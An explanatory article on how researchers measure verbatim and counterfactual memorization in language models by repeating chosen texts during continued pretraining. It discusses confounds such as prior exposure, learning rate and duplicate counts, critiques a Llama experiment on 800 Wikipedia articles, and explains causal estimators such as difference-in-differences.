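# Continued Pretraining on Repeated Text as an Experiment on Memorization: Design, Confounds and What It Can Show

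## Memorization, repetition and the need for a control group

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual shape of a recipe or a court ruling. But it also memorizes some passages from its training data and, given their opening words, reproduces the rest word for word. This matters for privacy, because training data can contain phone numbers and personal messages, and it matters for copyright. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, the lawsuit included a 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 could reproduce at length from their opening sentences, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on memorization.

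Researchers have long suspected that models memorize mainly the text that is repeated in their training data. One way to test this is to train a finished model a little further on chosen documents, repeating some more often than others and leaving out comparable documents as a control group. Researchers then check which documents the model can reproduce. Such experiments can show how much repetition memorization takes and how that varies across models and texts.

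### How a model trains

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

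Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step takes a batch, a small group of texts, and works out in which direction each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, would have to move to reduce the loss on that batch. In the simplest case the weights θ then change as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \times (\text{average gradient of the loss over the batch})$$

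The gradient gives the direction of each weight update, and the learning rate η sets its size. The optimizer is the rule for updating the weights; common optimizers such as Adam also use gradients from earlier steps. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

Pretraining is the long first training run on general text. Continued pretraining starts from a checkpoint and trains on more plain text with the same next-token objective, unlike the later tuning on instructions and conversations that turns a model into a chatbot. To get text out of a model, researchers in this field mostly use greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time.

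### Two meanings of "memorized"

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce part of its training text word for word when given the text before it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested for this with a method that many later studies adopted in some form. They prompted a model with the beginning of a training sequence, decoded greedily, and counted the sequence as extractable only if the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) all matched.

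Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a text than it would have if it had not trained on that text. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured it by taking the average share of a document's tokens that models predicted correctly after training on the document, and subtracting the average share for models trained without it.

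Verbatim and counterfactual memorization can differ widely for the same text. Thousands of source files carry the Apache license, and all four sizes of the GPT-Neo model that Carlini and colleagues tested could continue it perfectly. A new model trained without one of those files would still reproduce the license, because the other files contain it. The removed file therefore scores high on verbatim memorization and close to zero on counterfactual memorization. A private letter that occurs only once can show the opposite pattern. Suppose a model predicts half of the letter's tokens correctly after training on it, and would have predicted a third correctly otherwise. That is a large counterfactual effect, but the verbatim test would miss it, because a model that gets every second token wrong will never produce the required 50 correct tokens in a row.

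Real documents behave in much the same way. In a set of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a report printed in capital letters raised accuracy on that report by 65 percentage points. For a stock-options notice written from a template, the gain was under 4 points. Among articles with at least one near-duplicate, this gain, called the counterfactual score, tended to be smaller for articles with more near-duplicates (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction rises with the number of copies.

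The result depends heavily on what text the comparison leaves out. Removing one licensed file changes little while other copies of the license remain, but removing every copy would presumably change a great deal. Experiments that plant repeated text withhold all the planted copies from the control because they are designed to measure the combined effect of the repetitions.

### How repetition became the main suspect

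The first systematic evidence came from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which inserted random sequences, called canaries, into training data and then looked for them in the trained models. In one test, the sentence "The random number is 281265017" was added to a small collection of financial news used to train a model. Of the billion possible nine-digit endings to that sentence, the planted one was the most probable under the model. The second most probable differed from it by one digit and was about fifteen times less likely.

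This is convincing because the planted number was drawn at random. It differed from the other candidates only in that the researchers had planted it, so nothing else could explain its rank.

Carlini and colleagues also varied the number of insertions. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among the roughly one billion sequences used for Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Those inserted 10,000 times became about a thousand times likelier than a random alternative, which was still too little for extraction. In a far smaller English–Vietnamese translation model, four insertions were enough for full memorization. And the count was not the only thing that mattered: two models with almost identical accuracy but different training settings memorized the same canary to very different degrees. (Their name for the memorization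 score, confusingly, is "exposure". In experiments on repeated text, an exposure is simply one occasion on which training uses a given text.)

The 2022 study tested memorization of ordinary text rather than artificial canaries. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages, code and other material, so the researchers could count how often any string occurred in its training data. They grouped strings by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and took 1,000 strings per group at each of several lengths. The fraction that the model could complete rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points.

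Carlini and colleagues also compared models trained on deduplicated data, from which repeated text had been removed, with one trained on the original data. For strings with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing exact duplicates cut the memorized share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. This comparison is closer to an experiment, but deduplication changes the whole dataset at once, so it can't show the effect of adding a tenth copy of a text to nine others. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists duplication among the main known drivers of memorization.

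### What duplicate counts cannot show

Copy counts in an existing collection are hard to interpret because no experimenter assigned them. Whatever caused a text to be copied 500 times may also make it easy to predict.

Some often-copied text is formulaic. In the 2022 study, the researchers repeated their analysis on T5, a model trained on a different collection of web pages, and found that it had memorized strings with 138 to 158 copies more often than strings with 159 to 196. This happened because the group with fewer copies was mostly blank space, which any model predicts easily. A model can even complete some templated sequences perfectly without ever having trained on them, as *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) points out.

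Carlini and colleagues knew of this problem and used GPT-2, which had trained on other web text, as a baseline. It completed about 6 percent of the test strings, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. So skill at guessing does not explain most of what they measured. But GPT-2's training data may well have included some of the same popular passages, and the baseline does not show how much of the rise in completion rate from 2 copies to 900 comes from the copies themselves.

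Counts of exact copies also miss copies that differ slightly. Popular texts have many of these because people quote, trim and reformat them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that almost 30 percent of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy, differing in no more than four tokens, and that a tenth of them had as many near-copies as exact ones. Near-copies also add substantially to memorization. When the group planted ten versions of a 100-token sequence, a test for telling planted from unplanted sequences scored 0.90 if the versions were identical and 0.87 if each differed from the original in four tokens. A single copy scored 0.59, and guessing would score 0.5. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a summary of the group's later results, reports that near-copies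 with a tenth of the text changed keep 60 to 80 percent of the effect of exact ones. If the texts with the most exact copies also have the most near-copies, a study that counts only exact copies will overestimate the effect of each one.

It may also be unclear what counts as a copy. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates. Texts with the same number of copies can still differ in other ways. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) links memorization to a text's structural complexity among sequences with similar lengths and numbers of copies.

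An unplanned experiment inside the Pile shows how large such differences can be. The Pile's creators split each source at random into a training part and a test part, and repeated some high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times in training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, recognized this as a randomized trial. They compared training and test documents on Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile, and found only small gaps, much smaller than those between sources. Comparing Wikipedia with court opinions would therefore mostly have measured the difference between encyclopedias and court opinions, rather than the effect of Wikipedia's extra copies. However, the trial only compares zero copies with at most three, and the interesting part of the 2022 curve lies at much higher counts.

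### The experimental answer

The remedy is to assign the copies oneself. Collect a few hundred texts of one kind, shuffle them, and deal them into buckets. Texts in one bucket get a single exposure, those in the next perhaps 4, then 16, then 64. The control bucket gets none. Mix the repeated texts into ordinary training text, train the model, and test every text in every bucket with the same probe, that is, the same kind of prompt and the same scoring rule. The estimated effect of *k* exposures is then

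$$\text{effect}(k) = \text{mean score in bucket } k - \text{mean score in the control bucket}$$

The shuffle assigns texts to buckets regardless of content, so each bucket starts with about the same mix of famous, formulaic and much-quoted material. Those properties raise scores in the control bucket about as much as in the others, so subtracting the control score removes their effect. If a model recites 30 percent of the texts with 16 exposures and 5 percent of the control texts, the exposures account for about 25 percentage points. The buckets are balanced only on average, however, and in a bucket of 20 texts, two or three famous ones can skew the result.

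Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a model on Japanese newspaper articles for 60 epochs, saved it at several points, and prompted it to continue 1,000 of the articles. The similarity between its output and the real continuation rose from 0.19 after one epoch to 0.24 after 30. But four general Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and web text instead, scored between 0.18 and 0.22 on the same articles, so much of the score evidently reflects ordinary fluency in Japanese. Because all 1,000 articles were in the training set, the study had no control bucket to show how much the extra epochs would also have improved the model's continuations of articles it had not trained on.

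Using a common probe also matters, because measured memorization depends on the prompt. In the 2022 study, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the extractable share from 33 to 65 percent for the same model, the largest GPT-Neo.

Random assignment leaves two problems. The first is spillover: training on one document can change how well a model predicts another, as Wei and colleagues note of their own trial. If control texts share phrases with the repeated texts, the control scores rise too, and the measured effect of repetition is too small. Training a second, control model in the same way but without any of the test texts can reveal this. The second problem is timing. A text with 64 exposures scattered through a run has probably had one close to the end, and *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence that models memorize later data more readily.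 Unless the experimenter controls when the exposures occur, texts repeated more often will also tend to have been seen more recently.

### Starting from a finished model

Some researchers have run this experiment during a model's original pretraining, but that requires a lot of computation. To estimate counterfactual memorization, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, which would be infeasible with large models. Continued pretraining needs far less computation. Shilov and colleagues put their near-copies into 100 books and trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on them in about two GPU-hours. A university group can therefore experiment on a model it could not have afforded to train from scratch.

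In continued pretraining, researchers do not control the model's original training data. Some of the test texts may have been in it, perhaps many times, and developers seldom disclose enough to check. Randomization spreads this prior exposure evenly across the buckets but does not remove it, so the model may have seen a text in the one-exposure bucket 200 times in total. If the model could already recite half the texts, only the other half can show any effect. High scores in the control bucket can be a sign of prior exposure, but they can also occur because the text is easy to predict. Shilov and colleagues avoided most prior exposure by inserting newly generated sequences into books that were not in the model's original training data.

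The experimenter also chooses the settings of the new run, and these affect the result. Shilov and colleagues found that the amount of memorization after a fixed number of steps depended heavily on the learning rate. The starting checkpoint matters too. The Stanford AI Lab found that later checkpoints of a model memorized more of the text inserted into their training than earlier ones did. A result such as "16 exposures are enough" is therefore specific to the model, checkpoint and training settings used, and 16 copies scattered through the original pretraining data could have had a quite different effect.

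## Llama models and 800 Wikipedia articles

Most public experiments on memorization have used fairly small models, because few academic groups could train anything larger. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) ran a repetition experiment on seven models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. They used AxoNN, software they wrote for training a model across thousands of processors. Most of the paper is about this software, which they ran on Frontier and two other supercomputers.

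The models with 70 billion parameters memorized roughly half to two-thirds of the Wikipedia articles they trained on six times and about 5 percent of those they trained on once. Singh and colleagues inferred from this that very large models may leak text even when their training data contains no duplicates. The six-pass result is solid, but the inference from a single pass is much weaker, mainly because the models had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia before the experiment.

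### Design

Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 800 English Wikipedia pages, each at least 2,048 tokens long, to four buckets of 200. Pages in three of the buckets got one, four and six exposures respectively, and the fourth bucket was the control.

Six of the seven models came from Meta: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B for short), and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion. The smallest was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 2 (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, *TinyLlama*, 2024).

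Each run had 100 training steps of 128 samples each. During the first 50 steps, the model trained only on Wikipedia pages from outside the buckets, while the learning rate rose to 0.0003. This warm-up let the model adjust to Wikipedia text and to the restart of training before it trained on the target pages. Over the next 50 steps, Singh and colleagues injected the three buckets of target pages and lowered the learning rate to 0.00003.

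After training, the model received the beginning of each sequence and generated the last 50 tokens. A sequence counted as memorized only if all 50 were correct. If each sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the prompt contained 1,998 tokens. A prompt that long makes this a sensitive test of memorization.

The memorization test is also narrow. Singh and colleagues write that the 70B model memorized "entire documents", but they tested only about the final 2 percent of each sequence, after giving the model all the preceding text. A model can pass this test and still be unable to recite the rest of an article when given only its first paragraph.

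### Results

| Models | Trials | Memorized after one exposure | Memorized after six exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | about 5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | about 5% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | slower rise than at 70B | slower rise than at 70B |

The percentages are averages over the trials. Larger models had fewer trials, probably because they needed more hardware. The 405B model ran on 128 of Frontier's processing units, compared with eight for the 7B model.

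The 405B model could complete more than 10 percent of the control pages, which it had not trained on during the experiment. The smaller Llama 3.1 models could complete far fewer. Yet when trained on the target pages, the 405B model memorized them more slowly than the 70B models did.

Singh and colleagues call memorizing documents in a single pass "catastrophic memorization". They hypothesize that it begins above a certain model size. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data of a large enough model would not stop the model from reproducing private or copyrighted text. They also reran the experiment with the Goldfish loss, a training objective that skips some tokens, and this reduced memorization to about the level of the control pages.

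### The effect of six exposures

The 70B models memorized roughly nine to thirteen times as many of the pages with six exposures as of the pages with one. Pages were randomly assigned to the two groups, so prior differences between them are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Chance is not a plausible explanation either, even though 200 articles is a small sample. Singh and colleagues plot the lowest and highest scores across trials, but they do not say whether each trial used newly drawn buckets, so that range may not reflect variation from how articles were assigned to buckets. A calculation that is not in their paper gives a rough estimate of this variation. If 94 of 200 randomly chosen articles are memorized, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the underlying rate is 40 to 54 percent. For 134 of 200, it is 60 to 73 percent. The two intervals do not overlap, and both are far above the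 5 percent for one exposure.

But the size of the effect depends on the settings, several of which probably made the pages easier to memorize than in ordinary pretraining.

One is how much of the training text consisted of target pages. Singh and colleagues do not report this, but a rough estimate follows from their design. The three buckets required this many exposures in total:

$$200 \times 1 + 200 \times 4 + 200 \times 6 = 2{,}200$$

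The 50 injection steps had room for 50 × 128 = 6,400 samples. If each page filled one sample, target pages made up 34 percent of the samples, or 31 percent not counting pages that appeared only once. If longer pages took up several samples each, the share was higher. By comparison, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which measured harm to a model's predictions on other text, used a repeated share of 10 percent.

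A high share can change how a model learns. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Gemma models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. When the invented documents made up 50 or 100 percent of the samples, the models seemed to memorize them verbatim without first learning anything more general from them, so the researchers kept the share at 5 percent. The share in the Wikipedia experiment, estimated at a third, lies between these settings, and *FictionalQA* reports no results for a share that size.

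Batch size also matters, because a page has more influence on each update when the batch is small. The experiment used batches of 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, so one page supplied 1/128 of the average gradient. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports batches of 4 million tokens, of which a page of that length would be about 1/2,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a batch size that grew to 16 million tokens for the 405B model, which lowers the fraction to about 1/8,000. By this rough measure, one exposure in the experiment carried about 15 times as much weight as one in Llama 2's pretraining, and about 60 times as much as one late in the 405B model's pretraining.

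Training also ended at most 50 steps after each page's last appearance, so the experiment does not show how much the models would have retained after another trillion tokens.

Singh and colleagues do not report how they spaced the copies. If they scattered the copies at random over the 50 steps, the last of six exposures came about 7 steps before the end on average, and a single exposure about 25 steps before the end. Part of the difference between the two buckets could then reflect how recently the model had seen the page. But later exposures came at a lower learning rate, which should have weakened their effect. Without the schedule, readers cannot tell which of these effects was larger or separate either from the number of copies.

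The finding that six exposures caused the 70B models to memorize many articles still stands. But 47 and 67 percent are poor estimates of how much a model would memorize from six copies scattered through a pretraining corpus. They are more relevant to a company that further trains a 70B model on a small collection of its own documents, repeating them a few times.

### Does memorization begin at 70 billion parameters?

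Large models also memorized far more than small ones in both Llama families. After six exposures, memorization was under 1 percent for Llama 2 13B and 47 percent for Llama 2 70B. It was under 1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 67 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained the two families on different data, so a quirk of one training set is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Singh and colleagues go further and write that the ability to memorize efficiently "emerges" at larger scales. This suggests a threshold, but the evidence for one is thin because they tested no models between 13B and 70B. Meta trained a 34B Llama 2 model that would have helped fill the gap, but did not release it with the others.

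The scoring rule can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability *a*, independently of the others. Then it gets all 50 right with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = a^{50}$$

If errors were independent, a model with 91 percent accuracy per token would match all 50 tokens about 1 percent of the time, and a model with 98.5 percent accuracy would do so 47 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and some articles are much easier than others. But they show that a gain of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy per token could take a model from almost no matches to nearly half. Scores for individual tokens, or the loss on the last 50, would show whether the smaller models had learned nothing from six exposures or had learned something but not enough for a perfect match.

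Memorization appears to increase more gradually with model size in Meta's own measurements. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta prompted its pretrained models with English text from their training data and counted how often they reproduced the next 50 tokens. The rate roughly doubled with each step up in size, from 0.26 percent for the 8B model to 0.60 percent for the 70B model and 1.13 percent for the 405B model. These rates cover training text in general, most of which probably occurred far less often than six times in 50 steps, so they do not contradict the results on Wikipedia. But they give some reason to doubt that a distinct new ability appears at 70B.

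#### One learning rate for every size

Singh and colleagues used the same learning rates for all seven models. That sounds like a fair comparison, but developers usually train larger models with smaller steps. The published rates for these models differ by a factor of five:

| Model | Developer's peak learning rate | Experiment's peak rate relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.0004 | 0.75 times |
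| Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0003 | the same |
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00015 | 2 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.00008 | 3.75 times |

The learning rate was normal for the models that memorized almost nothing and twice the normal peak for those that memorized a great deal. Because relative learning rate rose with model size, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The restart was also more abrupt for the large models. Meta lowers the learning rate during pretraining. For Llama 2 70B, the rate fell to 0.000015, a tenth of its peak, and the experiment then raised it 20-fold. For the 405B model, the main schedule lowered the rate to 0.0000008, and a short final phase then reduced it to zero.

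Other experiments suggest that higher learning rates produce more memorization. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model tuned on mathematics problems at a rate of 0.000002 had still not memorized all of them after ten epochs, and a rate of 0.0002 led to faster memorization than 0.00005. *TRAP* (2026) reports evidence that higher rates do more than speed up the same learning. On a collection of essays, a small model memorized the least at the lowest rate, even though it trained for nine or ten epochs at that rate and only three to five at the higher ones. On a second dataset, MedCase, models with the same training loss leaked more if they had trained at a higher rate. The reason is unknown, but the paper suggests that a large step may store more of an example's details before updates from other examples can erase them.

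It is uncertain how this applies to the Llama models, because they all had the same absolute learning rate, while the experiments above varied the rate for a given model. If a rate of 0.0003 affects a 70B model more strongly than a 13B one, as Meta's choice of rates might suggest, the experiment exaggerates the effect of size. But a factor of two seems too small to explain a rise from under 1 percent to 47 or 67 percent, since the rates that gave clearly different results in the tuning experiment were at least four times apart. Most likely, size matters a lot and the learning rate makes its effect look somewhat larger. Running each model at several rates would settle the question.

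The learning rate is also the most likely explanation for the 405B model's slow progress. Singh and colleagues say that models of this size probably need different settings. At nearly four times the usual peak rate, updates may be so large that they disrupt what the model has already learned. But there was only one trial, so the slow progress could also be due to chance. The model's prior knowledge of some pages can't explain much of the slowdown. If it could complete 10 percent of the pages in every bucket at the start, it still had 90 percent left to learn.

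#### Two models of the same size

The two 70B models differ by 20 percentage points after six exposures, so something other than size evidently matters. It isn't possible to say what, because the models differ in several other ways. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, with different data mixtures. Llama 3.1 may have trained on each Wikipedia article more often. It may also be better at predicting text, which would make any passage easier to memorize.

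Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also divide text into tokens differently. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has one of 128,000, so Llama 3.1's tokens are longer on average. In a sample of English, they averaged 3.94 characters, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. Fifty tokens are therefore about 160 characters for Llama 2 and nearly 200 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 scored higher even though it had to reproduce about a quarter more text.

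A single curve through all seven models, from TinyLlama to the 405B model, would mix the effect of size with all the other differences between the model families. Comparisons among Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, or among the Llama 3.1 models, keep the tokenizer and, as far as is known, the training data the same.

### The largest model's control score

Singh and colleagues say that the 405B model had memorized over 10 percent of the control pages before the experiment began. Strictly speaking, they did not show this, because they describe testing those pages after training and report no test of the original model.

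By then the model had been trained on Wikipedia for 100 steps. If each page filled one sample, about 10,600 of the 12,800 samples came from outside the target buckets. Sentences or lists shared with those pages may have raised the control score. Training could also have lowered it, because large updates can erase memorized text, and the updates were unusually large for this model. The control score therefore reflects both prior exposure and any effect of the experiment itself.

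Spillover is unlikely to explain much of it, though. Llama 3.1 70B learned the target pages faster under the same procedure, but its control score stayed low. If 100 steps on other Wikipedia pages were enough to produce exact matches on control pages, the 70B model should have produced them too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same in their experiment, which also had a 50-step warm-up and tested the last 50 tokens. Some of their held-out documents described the same invented events, in the same styles, as the training documents. The models still reproduced almost none of the endings of those held-out documents at any point in training.

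So most of the 405B model's control score probably comes from pretraining. The score is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 15 percent if the model completed 20 of the 200 pages. It applies to long English Wikipedia articles, which developers value and often repeat in training, and is about ten times the 1.13 percent Meta found for English training text in general.

The control bucket can still serve as a baseline for the target pages even though the models were tested only at the end, because both went through the same run. Testing the models before training as well would have shown what each one already knew and which individual pages it then learned.

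### One pass is not a first exposure

The claim about single passes is based on about 10 articles out of 200, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. If the three trials used different articles, the total would be about 30 out of 600, and the interval would narrow to between 3.5 and 7 percent. The effect of the pass may be smaller than the raw score, since some control pages may match as well. If, for illustration, a 70B model completed 2 of its 200 control pages, one exposure would have added 4 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 8 points. A single pass therefore probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

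The greater difficulty is that the articles had almost certainly been in the models' pretraining data, so the added pass was not the first. Meta has not published how often Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 trained on each source, but it did for the first Llama. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia made up 4.5 percent of that model's training data and that the larger versions went through it 2.45 times. For Llama 2, Meta says only that it gave extra weight to "the most factual sources". If Wikipedia had kept the same size and share, Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens would have included about 3.5 passes over it, or more if it was given extra weight. TinyLlama went through its data about three times, and most of that data came from a cleaned-up replica of the first Llama's training set.

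These numbers include only the official copies. Other websites quote and republish Wikipedia articles, and web pages made up most of the first Llama's data. Across the original pretraining and the experiment, an article in the one-exposure bucket had probably appeared at least three or four times, and possibly a hundred.

The models could still have a head start from pretraining despite the low control scores. Those scores show that most models could not recite the pages, but a model also fails the test if it gets 49 of the 50 tokens right. One more exposure may be enough to fix the last error, so what looks like instant memorization could be the end of a process that began in pretraining. This could also explain part of the effect of model size. If larger models retain more from pretraining, more of their pages will be just short of a match when the experiment begins.

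Prior exposure is not enough to cause memorization, since the smaller models had also trained on Wikipedia and memorized hardly anything after six more passes. But the experiment cannot show that prior exposure is unnecessary, because it leaves open whether a 70B model would memorize 5 percent of new articles after one pass, or none. Biderman and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which verbatim memorization required more than a trivial amount of repetition. The argument about deduplicated data depends on whether a model can memorize new text in one pass, because a perfectly deduplicated dataset contains each text only once.

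*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on book excerpts in which the researchers first scored the candidates with a separate model and discarded those that appeared to be memorized already. They then formed buckets of 2,810 excerpts each. A rate of 5 percent in a bucket of that size has a confidence interval of about 4.3 to 5.9 percent, so using buckets this large would also remove most of the sampling error. In continued pretraining, though, screening for exact matches would remove only the pages that the model can already complete. Pages it has almost memorized would remain unless the researchers also checked the loss on each page.

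Using text that did not exist during pretraining avoids the problem of earlier copies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts. Before training on these documents, the models could complete almost none of them. After repeated passes, they reproduced many of the endings exactly. This confirms that repetition can produce verbatim memorization in a pretrained model without earlier copies. Running the same experiment on a 70B model, with a group of documents that each appear only once, would test catastrophic memorization directly.

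## Estimating memorization from held-out text

A control bucket is used to estimate how well a model would have predicted the trained texts if it had never trained on them, which nobody can observe. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used methods from economics to work out when held-out text can provide this estimate, and applied them to the Pythia models. Their framework also shows what is missing when researchers test a control bucket only after training, as Singh and colleagues did with their Wikipedia pages.

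### The score a text would have had

Suppose a model trains on a text *x* at step *g*, and researchers score the text at a later checkpoint *c*. Lesci and colleagues define the memorization of *x* as

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$$

Here *Y* is any score for how well the model predicts the text. The paper mostly uses the log-likelihood, which is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. ∞ means that the run never trains on the text. The formula takes the text's score after the model has trained on it and subtracts the score the text would have had at the same checkpoint if the run had skipped it. This difference is counterfactual memorization, defined for a single training run.

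The subtracted score is unobservable, because a run either includes a text or does not. Lesci and colleagues therefore average over all the texts that entered training at the same step, written G(x) = g:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau_{x,c} \mid G(x) = g\right]$$

A repetition experiment groups texts into buckets by number of exposures. Each bucket's average still contains a part we cannot observe, but here we can estimate it from comparable held-out texts.

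Many studies of verbatim memorization leave out the comparison with held-out text. Lesci and colleagues point out that an extraction rate alone measures the effect of training on the texts only if the model would have recited none of them without that training. This assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage but not for a short or simple one.

### Two estimators

The simplest estimate compares trained and held-out texts after training:

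$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}} = \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty)$$

The bars denote averages over texts. This difference estimator is unbiased if chance alone decided which texts the model trained on.

The difference-in-differences estimator also uses scores from before training. It compares how much the two groups changed:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

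Economists use this method to estimate, for example, the effect of a new law by comparing the change in the region that passed it with the change elsewhere. The method requires two assumptions in place of random assignment. The first, parallel trends, is that the trained texts' scores would have changed on average as much as the held-out texts' scores did if the model had not trained on them. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect on its score at the "before" checkpoint.

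An invented example, in log-likelihood per token, shows how the estimators differ:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained texts | −2.40 | −1.90 | +0.50 |
| Held-out texts | −2.35 | −2.30 | +0.05 |

The difference estimator gives −1.90 − (−2.30) = 0.40. Difference-in-differences gives 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

The trained texts improved by 0.50, and the held-out texts improved by 0.05, presumably because the model got better at this kind of text in general. Both estimators remove that general improvement. They disagree because the trained texts were initially 0.05 harder to predict. Closing that gap accounted for 0.05 of their improvement, which a comparison of final scores misses. An effect of 0.45 means training made each token about 57 percent more probable on average, compared with 49 percent for an effect of 0.40.

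If chance assigned the texts, the starting gap is the luck of the draw and both estimators are right on average. The better one is then the one with less noise. Lesci and colleagues derive the variances for *n* trained and *m* held-out texts, assuming that scores vary equally before and after training:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{diff}}) = \sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{m}\right), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{\tau}^{\text{did}}) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

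The standard deviation of scores across texts is σ, and ρ is the correlation between a text's scores before and after training. Difference-in-differences is more precise than the difference estimator whenever ρ is above 0.5, which is likely because a text with rare words or tangled grammar is hard to predict both before and after training. With 200 texts in each bucket, a σ of 0.4 and a ρ of 0.95, the standard error is 0.04 for the difference estimator and 0.013 for difference-in-differences. A gap of 0.05 between buckets of this size before training would be unremarkable, but it would change the difference estimate by about a tenth.

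The advantage mostly disappears with exact-match scoring. If the model cannot recite any of the texts at the start, both buckets initially score zero and the two estimates are identical.

### When the control texts are different

Researchers who study a finished model can't assign its training texts at random, so they often collect held-out texts afterward. This has caused serious problems in research on membership inference, the task of determining from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets used to evaluate membership inference tests. One of them, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from 2023 onward. A simple classifier that used only the words on each page, without a language model, recognized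 94.7 percent of the older pages while mislabeling 5 percent of the newer ones. The best published test that used a model recognized 43.2 percent. On all eight datasets, methods that didn't use the model beat the best published results.

Texts dated only a month apart can differ measurably. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a tag from a conference with a March deadline.

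When the held-out texts are newer than the trained ones, the difference estimate includes whatever makes older topics easier or harder to predict. Difference-in-differences removes that gap, provided it would have stayed constant without training on the older texts. If the rest of the training text is mostly old news, the model would improve more on the older texts even without training on them, and the estimate would be too high. Prior exposure can cause the opposite error. A model that partly remembers the older texts from pretraining may forget them during further training, while it has nothing to forget about the newer ones. Its predictions of the older texts would then have become worse if the experiment had left those texts out, so the estimate would be too low.

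An edited copy of a trained text is also an imperfect control, because a model may predict the original better for reasons other than memorization. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from the middle of six classic novels, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and checked that the new sentence did not occur in the main training data of the OLMo-2 models. In more than 90 percent of the pairs, the model predicted the original better, by about 0.4 per token, which is nearly the entire effect in the example above. The gap was about the same whether the original occurred once in the training data or a hundred times, so it seems to reflect the novelist's choice of a more fitting word rather than memorization.

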